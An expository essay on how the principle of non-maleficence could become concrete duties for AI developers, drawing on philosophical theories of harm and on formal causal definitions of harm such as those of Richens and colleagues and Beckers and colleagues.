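# Turning "Do No Harm" into Duties for AI Developers and Researchers

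## What would turn a norm against harm into a duty that someone can follow?

Non-maleficence is the principle that one should not cause harm, best known from the medical maxim "first, do no harm". Since about 2016, companies, governments and professional bodies have also included versions of it in codes of ethics for artificial intelligence. A developer, meaning a company or person that trains, adapts or releases an AI system, still has to work out which harms count and how much effort to avoid them is enough.

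Much of the difficulty lies in the step from a norm to a duty. *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2022) defines a norm as a rule of expected behaviour. A principle is more general, a consideration from which people derive rules for many different situations. A duty is more specific than either because it falls on somebody in particular, who can fail to fulfil it. Woodgate and Ajmeri prefer to keep the word "principle" for rules that people have drawn from a philosophical theory and could put into operation. They call the headings in AI codes, such as non-maleficence, "keystones", meaning themes that should underpin design. Most writers still call these headings principles, but the distinction reflects a fair worry that a theme can remain in a code for years without anyone deriving a rule from it.

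### Not harming, and helping

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics*, rules against harming are prohibitions that everyone must follow impartially, and they also give reasons for legal prohibitions. Rules of beneficence require people to actively do good, but they leave some room for partiality and rarely justify punishing people who ignore them.

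The philosopher Bernard Gert based his theory of obligation almost entirely on prohibitions. For Gert, obeying "Don't kill" is a duty for everyone, while helping people is an ideal that nobody is required to meet unless a profession or some other role makes it a duty. Gert counts preventing harm to others as helping. Most moral philosophers disagree and think some helping is obligatory too, though they have never agreed on how much.

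Much of what people ask of AI developers in the name of non-maleficence is prevention, such as securing a model against attackers or watching for misuse. If Gert is right, somebody first has to show that building AI is a role with duties of its own, as being a physician is. Developers can partly avoid this requirement, because a company that tests its own model before release is arguably taking care not to cause harm itself, rather than rescuing strangers from a danger somebody else made. The Belmont Report of 1978, the basis of American research ethics, instead lists "Do no harm" among the rules of beneficence.

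### Doing harm and allowing it

How well that reply works depends on the difference between doing harm and allowing it, which is easier to apply to a specific case. Suppose a company is about to release a general-purpose AI assistant. People will use it to draft letters and write code, and the company knows from its earlier models that many will also turn to it for emotional support, some late at night with nobody else to talk to. The company plans to run the assistant on its own servers, but it is also considering publishing the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model responds. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own machines and retrain it to drop its safeguards, and the company cannot take the copies back.

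In 1975, James Rachels made the classic attack on the distinction between doing and allowing harm, using two stories that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* retells. Smith drowns a young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and leaves him there. Rachels thought Smith's conduct no worse than Jones's and concluded that killing as such is no worse than letting die. Frances Kamm doubts that the two are equal, because she thinks that if killing the culprit would somehow bring the child back, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones.

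Warren Quinn's answer to Rachels is more useful to a developer. Quinn holds that doing harm requires a stronger justification than allowing it, and that this can be true even if an unjustified killing and an unjustified letting die are equally bad. The good that the assistant does for most users might then justify the company in failing to prevent some harm to others, but not in causing the same harm.

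Philippa Foot distinguished doing harm from allowing it by how a person is related to the sequence of events that ends in harm. A person does harm by starting the sequence or keeping it going when it would have stopped, and allows harm by removing a barrier that would have halted it or by failing to step in. Some parts of the case are easy to classify this way. If the assistant's replies make a frightened user's state worse, the company has plausibly started a harmful sequence. If a user is getting worse for unrelated reasons and the company does nothing, it has failed to step in.

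Publishing the weights is harder to classify because it looks like removing a barrier, and philosophers disagree about those cases. Quinn and Jonathan Bennett count removing a barrier as doing harm. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland treat it as a separate category, enabling harm, and hold that people should give up more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, and more still to avoid doing it. Jeff McMahan decides case by case. By his test, someone who removes a barrier merely allows the harm if they put it there and it either needs their continued effort or has not yet begun to work. The company seems to meet this test, since it built the safeguards and has to keep running them.

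Another of the encyclopedia's examples supports the opposite conclusion. A man stands on a gallows with a noose round his neck, and someone pulls the lever that opens the trapdoor. Samuel Rickless normally treats removing a barrier as allowing harm, but he calls this doing harm because no sequence of events threatened the man until the lever moved. The company resembles the hangman in one respect, because it made the danger that its safeguards hold back. That is a reason to doubt that publication counts as allowing harm, even if strangers do the damage.

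A developer's position also changes once a system is released. Jason Hanna discusses someone who poisons a teapot in the morning and can still warn the victim in the afternoon. Intuitively, the poisoner must give the warning, even if they could instead save five other people from drowning. The parallel is loose because the developer means no harm, but it suggests that a developer who learns that its released assistant is hurting people owes them more than a bystander would. Fiona Woollard argued in 2023 that how the distinction applies to people who design machines depends partly on conventions that do not exist yet.

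### Which harms the guidelines had in mind

The first wave of AI codes mostly left out such questions. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 sets of principles and guidelines, 88 per cent of them from after 2016. Non-maleficence appears in 60 of the documents and beneficence in 41. They concluded that the AI community put preventing harm ahead of promoting good, and suggested that this is partly due to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad things more weight. Their counting method may also explain some of the difference, because they treated "security", "safety", "protection" and "prevention" as mentions of non-maleficence, so a document about defending systems against hackers would count.

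The guidelines mainly used "harm" to mean discrimination, violation of privacy or bodily injury. The reviewers cite seven or eight documents for each of these, but only two for psychological harm and one for emotional harm. The company with the assistant would have found almost nothing about psychological or emotional harm, which it has most reason to worry about.

The guidelines also contained contradictory instructions. Under some, AI should never cause foreseeable or unintentional harm, while under others, some damage may be unavoidable and developers should assess and reduce the risks. Only three of the 84 documents specifically addressed developers or designers, and one addressed researchers. Jobin and colleagues reported that it remained unclear who should enforce the principles and how to resolve conflicts between them.

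The review's list of eleven principles is still in use. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) adopts it and explains non-maleficence as a requirement to avoid causing any type of harm.

### The seven parts of a usable duty

A duty that people can follow and others can check must specify who owes it and to whom, what triggers it, what the duty-holder must do and how well, how they show compliance, and what follows a breach. Philosophers have worked out at least one duty, the duty to rescue, in roughly this detail. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls influential, a person must help someone at risk of a significant loss if the help is necessary, is likely to work, poses no significant risk or burden to the helper, and brings a benefit that outweighs any burden.

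| Part of the duty | "Avoid harm" | Duty to rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes it | Open | Anyone in a position to help |
| To whom | Open | A person at risk of losing something basic |
| What triggers it | Open | A risk of significant loss that the helper's action is necessary, and likely, to prevent |
| What that party must do | Not cause harm, with "harm" undefined | Act to prevent the loss |
| How well | Open | Up to the point of significant risk, cost or burden |
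| How the party shows compliance | Open | Open |
| What follows a breach | Open | Legal punishment in some jurisdictions |

People manage to follow "Don't kill", which arguably has the same gaps, because they can comply at any moment by not killing anyone, and they usually know whether they have. The company, however, has a very large number of users, and some will probably end up worse off however carefully it builds the assistant. It may hear about them late or never. A strict reading of "avoid harm" would therefore forbid the release, while a loose reading would permit almost anything the company already wanted to do.

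Naming who owes the duty is the easy part. *Exploring the Ethical Concerns in User Reviews of Mental Health Apps* (2026) makes application designers responsible for preventing harm and mitigating risks, which fills in the first row of the table and hints at the fourth. The fourth row is harder to complete. Woodgate and Ajmeri found that every ethical principle they examined needs a definition of welfare, an account of what is good or valuable, before anyone can apply it. They also found little work to build on, listing only two of the 60 papers in their review under "Do No Harm".

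### From a principle to a set of tools

In *From What to How*, Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) made an early attempt to connect ethical principles with practical tools. They checked more than 1,000 search results, reviewed 425 sources, and arranged the tools they found in a grid of five principles and seven stages of development, from the business case to monitoring after launch. Between the principles and the tools, they added requirements adapted from the European Commission's guidelines. They divided non-maleficence into seven requirements: security, a fallback plan, accuracy, privacy, reliability, sound data, and attention to social impact, including effects on people's physical and mental wellbeing.

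The row for non-maleficence is filled in to show how the grid works. A developer starts with a set of principles for building privacy into a design, then does a privacy impact assessment, and then uses a program that cuts the data down to what the system needs. While building the model, the developer trains it to resist adversarial attacks, which are inputs crafted to fool it. The tool for testing is a method for verifying that an autonomous agent never deliberately takes an option it has classed as unsafe. The tool for launch is a list of questions for policy and legal advocates who are looking at automated systems in public services. The last entry is a privacy audit. Four of the seven entries concern privacy, and there is no tool for mental wellbeing, which was among the requirements.

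The company could work through this row and end up with better-protected conversations and a model that is harder to trick. It still would not know whether some users were withdrawing from their friends, or what it had to do if they were. The privacy tools might even make such withdrawal harder to detect. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) applies to AI the idea of a fiduciary duty, a duty to act in another's interest, owed by someone who has undertaken to do so and on whose judgment the other relies. According to the paper, some harms from assistants build up gradually and become visible only when a developer monitors users in aggregate. A developer could choose a design that makes such patterns undetectable and cite privacy as the reason. Publishing the weights would have a similar effect, since the company cannot monitor copies that run on other people's machines. Perhaps a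 developer can protect privacy and watch for harm at once, but somebody has to decide how much of one to give up for the other, and the grid does not cover that decision.

The grid covers only some of the seven parts. It lists things to do and roughly when to do them, and Morley and colleagues suggested that the tools could provide evidence of compliance. They did not specify how resistant to attack a model must be, or what happens to a developer who skips a stage. They did not claim to, and they warned against treating the grid as definitive rules or a checklist. They also admitted that most of the tools were hard to use and that hardly any dealt with deployment, and they thought it almost impossible, at that point, to measure what difference a tool made.

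Tools for trustworthy AI are no longer scarce. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) counted 938 in the OECD's catalogue as of July 2025, concentrated most heavily on transparency, fairness and robustness. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) repeats a common complaint that toolkits tend to be either too general to be useful in practice or too rigid to adapt to a particular setting.

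*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners and found wider adoption of responsible AI practices since 2023. More than 120 of those studies found that even people whose job is responsible AI often lack the expertise or training for it. In one study from 2023, many practitioners would have fulfilled a duty to use a fairness toolkit, even though they ran every metric in it without understanding what the metrics meant, then used the ones they picked to argue that their model was fair.

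## What counts as harming someone?

Suppose a user of the company's assistant has become lonelier over a year of late-night conversations with the assistant. The loneliness is bad for that person, but most philosophers would want to know more before concluding that the assistant harmed them, especially how the year would have gone without it.

The counterfactual comparative account defines harm by that comparison. An act harms someone if and only if that person would have been better off without it. In *Harm: Omission, Preemption, Freedom*, Nathan Hanna (2015) states the definition for events in general. An event is overall harmful for a person if and only if the person is better off in the closest possible world where the event does not occur than they are as a result of the event. A possible world is a complete way things could have gone, and the closest is the one most like the actual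 world apart from the missing event. An event can be harmful in one respect, which philosophers call "pro tanto" harm, and still be beneficial overall. Life-saving surgery, for example, is harmful in that the surgeon has to cut the patient open, but it is beneficial overall.

The account gives the natural answer in many cases. Thieme's *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* starts with a student who gets a vaccine. The injection hurts, but without it she would have fallen ill, so the vaccine benefits her overall. The account also explains how a painless death can harm someone who feels nothing afterwards, since the person loses good years they would otherwise have had. Pitcovski and Peet (2022) criticize the account in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, but they think no other available account can deal with harms of this kind. The account also provides a measure of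 harm, which is how much worse the person's life is than the one they would otherwise have had.

Supporters add that the account leaves open what makes a life go well, so people who disagree about that can all use it. In *Harm: The Counterfactual Comparative Account, the Omission and Pre-emption Problems, and Well-being*, De Villiers-Botha (2018) argues that this neutrality is illusory because people bring implicit views about wellbeing into their judgments of harm.

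### Preemption, omission and non-identity

Preemption occurs when one cause produces a bad outcome that another would otherwise have produced. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. He would have died anyway, so the account implies that the heart attack did not harm him. Alastair Norcross devised a more troubling case, in which a man named Knight flies into a rage and chokes a philosopher named Phil. Without his anger management classes, Knight would have torn Phil limb from limb. Phil is better off than he would have been without the choking, so the account implies that the choking benefited him. Bradley points out that attackers could then make their attacks beneficial just by becoming people who would otherwise do something much worse.

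Omission is a problem because failing to benefit someone can look like harming them. In one example, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, so Batman seems to have harmed him by keeping his own property. If the account implies this, it threatens the distinction between non-maleficence and beneficence, because a duty not to harm would require people to give gifts.

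In non-identity cases, the act also determines who exists. Derek Parfit described a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a child now and gives it a bad start in life. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child, from a different egg and sperm, and given that child a better start. The child she has is glad to be alive and would not otherwise have existed. Her decision therefore makes nobody worse off than they would have been, yet many people think she had a strong moral reason to wait.

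One response is to drop the comparison and say that she harms the child by causing it to be in a bad state. Gardner (2014) rejects that account of harming but thinks another explanation in terms of harm could still work. The reason to wait may instead have nothing to do with harm to anyone, in which case some principle other than a duty not to harm would have to cover such choices.

### Bradley's proposal and Hanna's reply

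Bradley set out requirements for a good theory of harm, which *Harm* (Rabenberg 2015) lists. The theory must fit the clear cases and cover different kinds of beings, both as causes of harm and as victims. It must not assume that harming is wrong or rely on a particular theory of wellbeing. It must identify what all harms have in common and make sense of why people care about harm, both for themselves and in morality. In *Doing Away with Harm* (2012), Bradley found that no account met all these requirements. He called the notion "a Frankensteinian jumble" and concluded that moral theorists should replace it with better-behaved concepts.

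Hanna thinks this is premature. He argues that the account implies much less about omissions than Bradley supposed. If Batman considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it, the closest world without that decision may be one where the idea never crossed his mind, and Robin gets no car there either. But Batman was about to hand over the golf clubs, so Hanna accepts that he harms Robin slightly in that case. The Joker surely harms Robin by depriving him of the clubs, and he does it only by changing Batman's mind, so the change of mind must harm Robin too. Hanna suspects that people resist this conclusion because they are more willing to call an act harmful when they think it is wrong. Anyone who thinks the loss of golf clubs is too trivial to count as harm can add a minimum size of loss to the account.

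The argument about the Joker is hard to fault, but accepting it means giving up the idea that there is a strong reason against every harm, since harms would include permissible changes of mind about presents. Hanna is willing to give up that idea. "Do no harm" would then need a further theory to pick out the harms that matter. Neil Feit has also defended the account by giving harm a smaller role in moral theory, but *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) argues that this defence fails.

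Hanna distinguishes overall harm from pro tanto harm in the heart attack case. The attack is pro tanto harmful, or harmful in some respects, because it hurts and kills, but it is not harmful overall unless it hurts more than the cannonball would have. Bradley himself grants that Batman would probably not care which of the two killed him.

Knight's attack requires a change to the account. For free acts, Hanna compares what happened with the closest world in which the agent does not freely perform an act of that type. The agent's most fundamental intention determines the type. Knight's was to hurt Phil, and his restraint affected only how he did it. Phil would have been better off if Knight had not tried to hurt him at all, so the choking counts as harm. If Knight had so little control that choking Phil was the only way to stop himself from doing worse, Hanna accepts that the choking benefited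 Phil.

Daniel Immerman gives a counterexample to Hanna's revised account in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*. Suppose Knight also believes that hitting people with a baseball bat improves their character. If he had not wanted to hurt Phil, he would have hit him with the bat to help him, and Phil would have ended up even worse off. Hanna's account then implies that the choking was harmless.

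Immerman proposes a simpler comparison, on which people harm someone if they leave that person worse off than if they had done nothing. This gives the right answer for both versions of Knight. It also avoids a mistake in the other direction. If someone cheers up a sad friend with a few kind words, but would otherwise have taken her out for a meal she would have enjoyed more, the original account implies that the kind words harmed her. Immerman's account implies that they did not, because she would have been sadder if the person had said nothing.

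In *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg reply that Immerman's proposal fails when someone does several things at once. Suppose a person pats a friend on the back while stepping hard on the friend's foot. Doing nothing would have spared the friend both, so the pat seems to count as harmful too. This is a serious problem for applying the proposal to companies, which nearly always do many things at once.

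### Worse than before, or simply badly off

The historical account compares a person's condition after an event with their condition before it. This handles preemption, because a broken arm is worse than the healthy arm the victim had a moment earlier, even if someone else was about to break it. The main difficulty is that people can harm someone by stopping them from getting better. In one of Rabenberg's cases, Bob has a cold that will clear up today unless somebody warms the room. Somebody does, and Bob stays ill for another day. His cold never gets worse, yet he seems to have been harmed.

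Rabenberg keeps the historical test and adds a second one, on which preventing an improvement also harms a person if it leaves them badly off. Bob's cold meets this condition. Rabenberg thinks the warm room would not have harmed Bob's health if he had been healthy and it had only stopped a pill from turning him into a bodybuilder. The two tests together fit the cases well but come closer to the kind of list that Bradley wanted to avoid. *What it means for an event to harm* defends a historical baseline differently, as part of the view that an event harms people by causing them to be worse off.

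Seana Shiffrin (2012), in *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, rejects both kinds of comparison. Preventing harm seems to matter more than providing a comparable benefit, and often more than providing a greater one. This priority is hard to explain on comparative accounts, which treat harm and benefit as mirror images. For Shiffrin, harm is a condition so foreign or opposed to a person that it substantially conflicts with their will or is severely disconnected from it.

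Rabenberg objects that mice can be harmed though they probably have no wills in this sense, and that breaking a severely depressed person's arm harms them even though they may want nothing. Shiffrin replies to the first point that she is seeking a central notion of harm to persons. A broader version of her view would count any bad condition as a harm, which would cover the mouse and the broken arm. But it also seems to count some improvements as harms. If a magician replaces someone's severed arm with one that aches and often goes numb, the patient is still in a bad condition, but the magician has hardly harmed them.

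### Wrongful setbacks

Joel Feinberg asked in *Harm to Others* (1984) what the criminal law may forbid. For that purpose, he defined harm as a setback to someone's interests that also wrongs them. The restriction makes sense in criminal law because some setbacks should not be crimes, such as a shopkeeper losing customers to a better shop.

A definition of harm as a wrongful setback is too narrow to serve as a general account. Bradley observes that a falling boulder harms the person under it in the same way whether or not somebody pushed it. Someone who justifiably shoots an attacker in self-defence also harms the attacker without wronging them. The definition also makes duties harder to write, because "avoid harm" would mean only "avoid wrongful setbacks", and developers would still need another rule to determine which setbacks are wrongful.

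### Harm by several events, and Thieme's question

Suppose two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed the victim instantly. If either person had not fired, the victim would still have died from the other's shot, so the counterfactual account implies that neither shot was harmful overall. Feit's solution is to consider the events together: a group of events harms someone if it is the smallest group such that the person would have been better off if none of them had occurred.

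Feit's account explains how the two shots could be harmful when neither made a difference alone. But it attributes the harm to the pair of shots, and a duty has to apply to a particular person, so the account does not by itself show that either gunman broke a duty not to harm. It also does not help with Knight, because, as Hanna points out, it still counts Knight's choking of Phil as beneficial.

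Thieme keeps the counterfactual comparison but restricts which alternatives count. In one example, Jill punches Jack, a rising film star, and ruins his career. She could easily have left him alone, but if she had not punched him, she would have shot him dead. Compared with the shooting, the punch looks like a favour. Thieme thinks the relevant comparison is between attacking Jack and leaving him alone.

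In other cases, Thieme finds the relevant comparison by asking whether the person's life in each available outcome is close enough to the best one to be worth wanting. A life is close enough if how well the person fares in it is closer to the best available outcome than to the worst. This divides the options into two groups, and an act harms someone if it falls in the worse group. Leaving Jack alone is the only available option that gives him a life worth wanting, so the punch falls in the worse group with the shooting and harms him.

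Another of Thieme's cases shows an awkward consequence of this account. Claire runs a hedge fund. If she keeps her current investments, she will continue to live very well. If she buys into company X, she will be slightly worse off, and buying into company Y or Z would ruin her life. Thieme concludes that buying X benefits Claire overall, because the outcome is much closer to the best one than to ruin. If Y and Z were not available, however, buying X would be her worst option, and the same purchase would be a harm under Thieme's definition. An agent choosing for somebody else could apparently turn a small harm into a benefit by making a much worse option available too.

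Thieme admits that "close enough" is vague and has so far worked out the account only for acts by a single agent. *The New Challenge of Preemption and Overdetermination* (Thieme, 2026) argues that no version of the counterfactual account can adequately meet a new challenge from such cases.

### When there is no fact about what would have happened

Most of these objections concern unusual cases. In *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), Adam Wingårdh argues that the account also gets most ordinary cases wrong. On his view, it is usually neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harm nor that they would not have been. A thief who breaks a pedestrian's arm has clearly harmed them, but without the attack the pedestrian might have walked safely home or stepped in front of a bus, and perhaps nothing settles which would have happened.

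Pitcovski and Peet had already made a similar argument from physics. If the laws of nature involve chance, as some interpretations of quantum mechanics hold, then the closest worlds without an injury include a few where something bizarre happens. Suppose someone dies at 20. In three of the closest worlds where they survive, the rest of their life adds 2, 4 and 6 units of wellbeing respectively. In a fourth, a freak quantum event damages the brain's pain centre, and the rest of their life subtracts 10. The death then has no definite value for that person, and could be anything from a harm of 6 to a benefit of 10.

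Supporters of the account could reply to this argument in several ways, some of which would also help against Wingårdh. They could insist that one of these worlds is the closest as a brute fact, but then nobody could know which world that was, so nobody could know that a famine had harmed its victims. They could instead count an event as harmful if the person does better in most of the closest worlds without it, or treat worlds with freak events as more distant.

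Pitcovski and Peet show that both of these repairs give the wrong result when the freak event happens in the actual world. Suppose a passer-by stops someone from pushing Buster off a cliff. Buster's life has been miserable and looks set to remain so, until a freak quantum event in a watching billionaire's brain leads the billionaire to give him ten billion dollars. He then lives splendidly, so the rescue benefited him. Now suppose that he had died. In most of the closest worlds where somebody saves him, he gets no gift and stays miserable. The repaired accounts therefore imply that his death would have benefited him too.

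This is a problem for a theory of harm, but a rule for developers could probably work despite it. Counting the closest worlds seems the most useful reply to Wingårdh, because it does not require there to be one fact about what would have happened. But it changes the original account, since harm would then depend on how a person fares across a range of possibilities.

Norcross has a different reason for thinking the comparison has no fixed answer. He thinks the context of a conversation determines which alternative is relevant. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard account against this view and concludes that many facts about who has harmed whom are secure.

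### Risks that never materialise

Suppose someone loads one bullet into a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and the stranger never finds out. On the counterfactual account, this does the stranger no harm, because their life goes exactly as it would have otherwise.

A proposal by Judith Thomson could support the opposite answer. She suggested that a fall in someone's chances of becoming better off is itself a way of becoming worse off. A rise in someone's chances of dying might count in the same way. Rabenberg rejects the proposal, partly because people want good chances only for what they might gain, whereas the components of wellbeing are desirable for their own sake. That objection applies equally to risk, since the stranger's safety from the bullet matters because of what the bullet would do.

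Rabenberg also objects that a person whose life could not be better has no chance of improving it, so the chance of improvement cannot be part of wellbeing. This objection does not apply to risk, because a perfect life could include complete safety. Some philosophers do think that imposing a risk can be a harm in itself. John Oberdiek, for example, argues that it takes away people's safe options and so reduces their autonomy.

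Rabenberg's first objection seems the stronger consideration, at least if the sleeper had no plans that the risk could disrupt. But almost everyone would agree that pulling the trigger was wrong, and a duty can forbid it even if the risk itself is not a harm. That duty would apply to conduct that creates the danger, such as releasing a model without testing it, and a developer could breach it even if nobody got hurt. If people learn of the risk, their fear and the cost of their precautions are harms on almost any account.

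### Writing duties without an agreed definition

A code or a contract does not have to meet Bradley's requirement that a theory identify what all harms have in common. Its drafters can follow his advice and name particular injuries, such as death, broken bones, lost savings or worsening depression. Philosophers who disagree about Robin's golf clubs agree that most of these are harms. But a list covers only what its drafters thought of, and the early AI guidelines that Jobin and colleagues reviewed hardly mentioned psychological harm. A list also does not settle whether the assistant made the lonely user's condition worse.

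Deciding what counts as harm requires a baseline against which to compare the user's condition. Immerman notes in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account* that many accounts share one form, in which people harm someone if they leave that person worse off than in the baseline case. Those who write a duty can adopt this form and choose the baseline themselves. Computer scientists do something similar when they build a default into a formal definition of harm.

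Suppose that without any assistant, a user's mood would stay the same in the first and third cases below and recover in the second.

| What happens to the user | Compared with before | Compared with what the company would have done instead | Compared with the company doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood gets worse, but the company would otherwise have released a version that made it worse still | Harm | No harm | Harm |
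| Mood stays low, and the company would otherwise have released nothing | No harm | Harm | Harm |
| Mood improves a little, but the company would otherwise have released a version that improved it more | No harm | Harm | No harm |

The middle baseline is the original counterfactual account, and it is a poor choice for a rule because the company controls its own alternatives and could escape blame by planning to release something worse. Comparing users with their earlier selves is easy, but it misses harm to people whom the assistant keeps from recovering, and it counts declines that would have happened anyway as the assistant's fault. Doing nothing is probably the best of the three, although the rule must define "nothing". If the company withdraws an older assistant on the day it releases the new one, the rule must specify whether users keep the old one in the baseline. It must also specify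 whether a rival's product would fill the gap, which affects how far a company can excuse itself on the grounds that someone else would have done the same.

The company could estimate this baseline by giving the assistant to a randomly chosen group of volunteers, withholding it from the rest, and comparing the two groups after a year. If the group with the assistant were lonelier, that would be good evidence that it had made some people worse off, even if nobody could say which ones. That evidence could justify a duty to fix or withdraw the assistant, but a duty to compensate particular users would also require a rule about who qualifies.

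## Can harm be put into a formula that a developer could apply?

Computer scientists have tried to turn the counterfactual comparison into something a program can calculate. They start from a causal model, which is a list of variables, each with an equation that determines its value from its causes. In a model of a medical treatment, the variables might be the drug a patient takes and whether the patient survives. The equation for survival would also include background facts about the patient, such as an allergy. To find what would have happened otherwise, the modeller keeps the same background facts, changes the drug, and solves the equations again.

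### Harm as a shortfall against a default

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, used such models to write the counterfactual comparative account as a formula. The modeller chooses a default action, such as giving no treatment, and a utility function, which assigns a number to how good each outcome is for the person affected. The harm to that person is then:

harm = the larger of 0 and (utility under the default − utility under the action taken)

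An action's expected harm is the average of this figure over all possible outcomes. People who do better than they would have under the default add nothing to it, so their gains cannot cancel someone else's loss. Richens and colleagues define benefit the same way, with the subtraction reversed. They prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the action's average utility minus the default's. Anyone who looks only at average utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm that comes with equal extra benefit.

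Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. The survival rate is 80 per cent under either treatment.

The causal model contains three independent background facts. Half of patients are robust enough to recover untreated, 40 per cent are resistant to treatment 1, and 20 per cent have a fatal allergy to treatment 2. Patients on treatment 1 die only if they are resistant and not robust, and those patients would have died untreated, so the expected harm is 0. Patients on treatment 2 die if they are allergic. Half of the allergic patients are robust and would have lived without treatment, so the expected harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

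| Per 100 patients | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Live, but would have died untreated | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Harm-penalised score, with a weight of 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The score in the last row is average utility minus expected harm times a weight that Richens and colleagues call harm aversion. With a weight of 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Each death the treatment causes already lowers the average utility, so a weight of 1 makes it count twice as much as a life saved.

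Suppose the company with the assistant is choosing between two features for a million users. A daily check-in message would make 3 per cent of them less lonely and harm nobody. A companion persona would make 4 per cent less lonely and 1 per cent lonelier by the same amount. A randomised test that compares only averages would find no difference, even though the persona would leave 10,000 people worse off. If the company gives each person harmed twice the weight of each person helped, the check-in scores 30,000 and the persona scores 20,000 (40,000 minus 20,000).

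Harm aversion is different from ordinary caution about risk. Richens and colleagues imagine an investor, Alice, who has put $80 into the stock market and expects a return of about $100, give or take $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds a certain $10, or cancel the investment and return the $80. If its objective penalises variation in the return, it never makes the clever trade. It multiplies the investment when the penalty is small and cancels when the penalty is larger, because the objective treats losses the assistant causes the same as swings in the market. If the objective instead penalises harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, the assistant never cancels, but it makes the clever trade only when the weight on harm is above roughly 12. Below that, it multiplies the investment by 20 and could turn a loss of $100 into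 one of $2,000. A developer could therefore apply the formula with a low weight and still build a reckless system.

Richens and colleagues also prove that developers cannot reliably avoid the problem by training a system on outcomes alone, even with feedback from people who penalise harm. For any such objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes would lead the system to choose a needlessly harmful action, even if it were retrained after the change. An action is needlessly harmful if another would do at least as well on average with less harm. The theorem establishes that such a change exists, but not that a developer is likely to encounter it.

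One test of the formula used a model of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, fitted to clinical trial results. The dose with the best average effect was 19.3 mg a day, and setting harm aversion to 100 lowered the recommended dose to 17.3 mg. A somewhat lower dose could cut expected harm by 90 per cent and lose only 2 per cent of the average effect. That would be an excellent trade-off, but the estimate depends on assumptions about how the same patient would respond to different doses, which the trials could not test.

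### Harm as causing an outcome below a default

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm using a default utility instead of a default action. On this definition, an action harms someone if the outcome's utility for that person is below the default, and if choosing the action over some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one.

"Caused" has a technical meaning here. The simplest test of causation asks whether the outcome would have happened without the action. Beckers and colleagues use a broader notion, actual causation, which lets the modeller change the action while holding some other facts as they actually were. This helps with preemption, where a backup cause would have produced the same outcome if the action had not.

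In one of their cases, a drone has to decide whether to bomb a camp it cannot clearly identify. One of two neighbouring camps holds refugees, and the other holds rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone bombs the camp, which turns out to be the refugees'. They would have died anyway, so by the simple test the bombing did not harm them. But the rebels did not kill them. If the modeller keeps that fact fixed and removes the bomb, the refugees live, so the bombing harmed them.

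In another case, a self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead. Its driver, Bob, would need ten seconds to take over, but the crash is eight seconds away. The car steers into a safety fence and injures Bob, though less badly than the crash would have. Beckers and colleagues assign a utility of 1 to no injury, 0.5 to hitting the fence and 0 to the crash, and they set the default at 1. The crash never happened, and if that fact is held fixed, Bob would have been unhurt had the car not hit the fence, so the car harmed him.

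They also define strict harm, which adds the requirement that the alternative would not have been even worse. If the car's only alternative was to do nothing, it did not strictly harm Bob, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob answers that the car could have alerted him and he would have swerved around the obstacle. If the model includes that option and Bob is right that he would have avoided the obstacle, the car strictly harmed him. A manufacturer that writes the list of options can therefore avoid a finding of strict harm by leaving some out.

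Richens and colleagues handle preemption with a variant of their formula that ignores chosen causal paths, such as the one by which the bombing prevented the massacre. Beckers and colleagues object that without a rule for choosing paths, modellers can tailor the result. Richens and colleagues reply that holding facts fixed produces false accusations. In their example, a soldier is drowning in a river while an officer watches from the bank. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot if the officer does not. The officer stays put and the soldier dies, as he would have either way. But the sniper waiting for a rescue never fired, and if that fact is held fixed, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier.

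Both objections seem right. Choosing paths gives a company too much discretion when it assesses its own product, though an auditor could reduce the problem by requiring the company to name the paths before it sees any results.

The definitions also give different results for the two treatments. Richens and colleagues point out that treatment 1 becomes harmful if the alternatives include treatment 2. In their model, 16 patients in 100 would die on treatment 1 and live on treatment 2. With survival as the default utility, treatment 2 also harms 16 in 100, so the reason to prefer treatment 1 disappears. A modeller can restore it by making "no treatment" the only alternative, but that amounts to choosing a default action after all.

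### Who sets the default, and whose utility counts

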